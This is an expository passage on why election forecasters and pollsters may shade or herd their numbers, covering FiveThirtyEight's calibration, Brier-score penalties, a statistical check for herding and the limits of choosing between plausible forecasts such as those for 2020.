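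### Why forecasters shade their probabilities

When slight dishonesty in a probability wouldn't show up in a track record, forecasters can adjust their numbers slightly to suit themselves. Gelman and colleagues describe pressures to adjust them in both directions.

Forecasters who make bold predictions attract attention, and people often forgive them when they are wrong. Shortly before the 2016 election, the cartoonist Scott Adams gave Trump a 98 percent chance of winning in a landslide. Trump won but lost the popular vote, and Adams celebrated reaching 100,000 Twitter followers. Wang, who had been almost certain that Clinton would win, appeared in The New York Times after the election to explain the polls.

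Gelman and colleagues compare the forecaster to a car mechanic who isn't sure what is wrong with a car. A mechanic who admits doubt may lose the job to a less scrupulous rival who sounds certain. Election forecasters are similarly tempted to sound more certain than they are, since readers tend to prefer confident advisers.

Wang wrote in the comments on Princeton Election Consortium's *On the wisdom of crowds of pollsters* (2010) that "the person who claims the greatest certainty should get the most credit". He considered a Republican House and a Democratic Senate certain that year, and both happened. But Republicans won 242 House seats and Democrats won 53 Senate seats, both outside the post's 95 percent ranges of 227 to 233 and 50 to 52. Giving Wang credit for his certainty about who would win each chamber would have rewarded a forecast that was too certain about the number of seats.

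Forecasters with a reputation to protect have a reason to be too cautious, because a bold forecast that fails may hurt them more than a bold success helps. If their "50 percent ranges" really have a 70 percent chance of containing the result, few readers will complain that the ranges are too wide. Gelman built a presidential forecasting model in 1992 and later gave up forecasting elections partly because "one bad-luck election could make us look like fools".

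FiveThirtyEight may have been cautious in this way. Silver wrote in 2020 that the site made "fairly conservative choices", especially about extreme outcomes, and that "our 20%s really mean 20%". Gelman and colleagues found from the site's own calibration chart that political events given a 20 percent chance had happened 14 percent of the time, and those given an 80 percent chance had happened 88 percent of the time. Its sports forecasts appeared well calibrated, which suggests that its forecasters knew how to calibrate. But the political forecasts cover only a few election years, and shared polling errors could easily produce a gap that size.

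The penalty for this kind of caution is small under a proper score. Saying 80 percent when the true chance is 88 percent adds an average of 0.08², or 0.0064, to the Brier score. A forecaster may accept that penalty to look less foolish after an upset.

Competition can push forecasters away from the consensus or toward it. When only the most accurate forecaster wins attention, each has a reason to exaggerate any information the others lack. A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid looking incompetent is safer staying close to the consensus. Forecasters may also change their numbers if they expect readers to average them. Someone who believes a candidate's chance of winning is 70 percent, and knows that a rival will say 50, can bring the average to 70 by saying 90.

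News organisations also want something new every day, but a good forecast may hardly change for weeks. They can respond by reporting tiny changes in the win probability. These changes give readers the impression that the race is moving, though Gelman and colleagues consider them essentially noise.

### Why pollsters may publish similar numbers

Pollsters have similar reasons to stay close to the consensus. If only one firm shows a candidate far ahead and that candidate loses, people will remember its mistake, but no firm stands out if they all make the same one. Gelman and colleagues mention the concern that pollsters "herd", adjusting away results that disagree with other polls, and the opposite concern that some firms seek attention with surprising results.

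Pollsters can herd, or bring their results closer to those of other firms, without inventing any answers. They can choose the weights or the likely-voter rule that gives the most typical result, or decide not to publish an unusual poll. Herding makes each poll look more reliable but makes the average less informative, because the firms are partly copying one another. A modeller who treats agreement between polls as evidence of accuracy will be overconfident.

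Readers can check whether polls agree more closely than chance would explain. With 800 random respondents in a close race, sampling error alone gives the margin a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. An unbiased poll then has a 52 percent chance of landing within 2.5 points of the true margin, and ten independent polls have about a 1 in 700 chance of all doing so. If ten polls agree that closely, something has reduced the variation. The cause could be herding, but weighting respondents by how they voted last time also makes polls more alike. The check also can't show whether the polls are close to the true margin.

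### Choosing between plausible forecasts

As Grimmer and colleagues object, checks like these can eliminate implausible forecasts but can't settle a choice between plausible ones.

That limit is real, but implausible forecasts are common enough to make the checks worthwhile. Before the 2016 vote, readers could question a forecast above 99 percent by asking what polling error it assumed. The standard House model had a long academic history, yet there were 61 surprises where it predicted about one. House elections provide far more evidence about district surprises than presidential elections can, so some arguments about assumptions can be settled.

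The checks cannot always show which of two forecasts is better. In September 2020, Gelman and colleagues compared FiveThirtyEight's forecast with The Economist's and wrote that there was "no easy way to choose" between them. FiveThirtyEight's correlations looked too low, but its national forecast of 53 percent for Biden, give or take 3, was as reasonable as The Economist's 54, give or take 2. Biden then won with 52.3 percent of the two-party vote. If both forecasts are treated as bell curves, that share favours The Economist's by less than 1.1 to 1, and his win alone favours it by 1.2 to 1.
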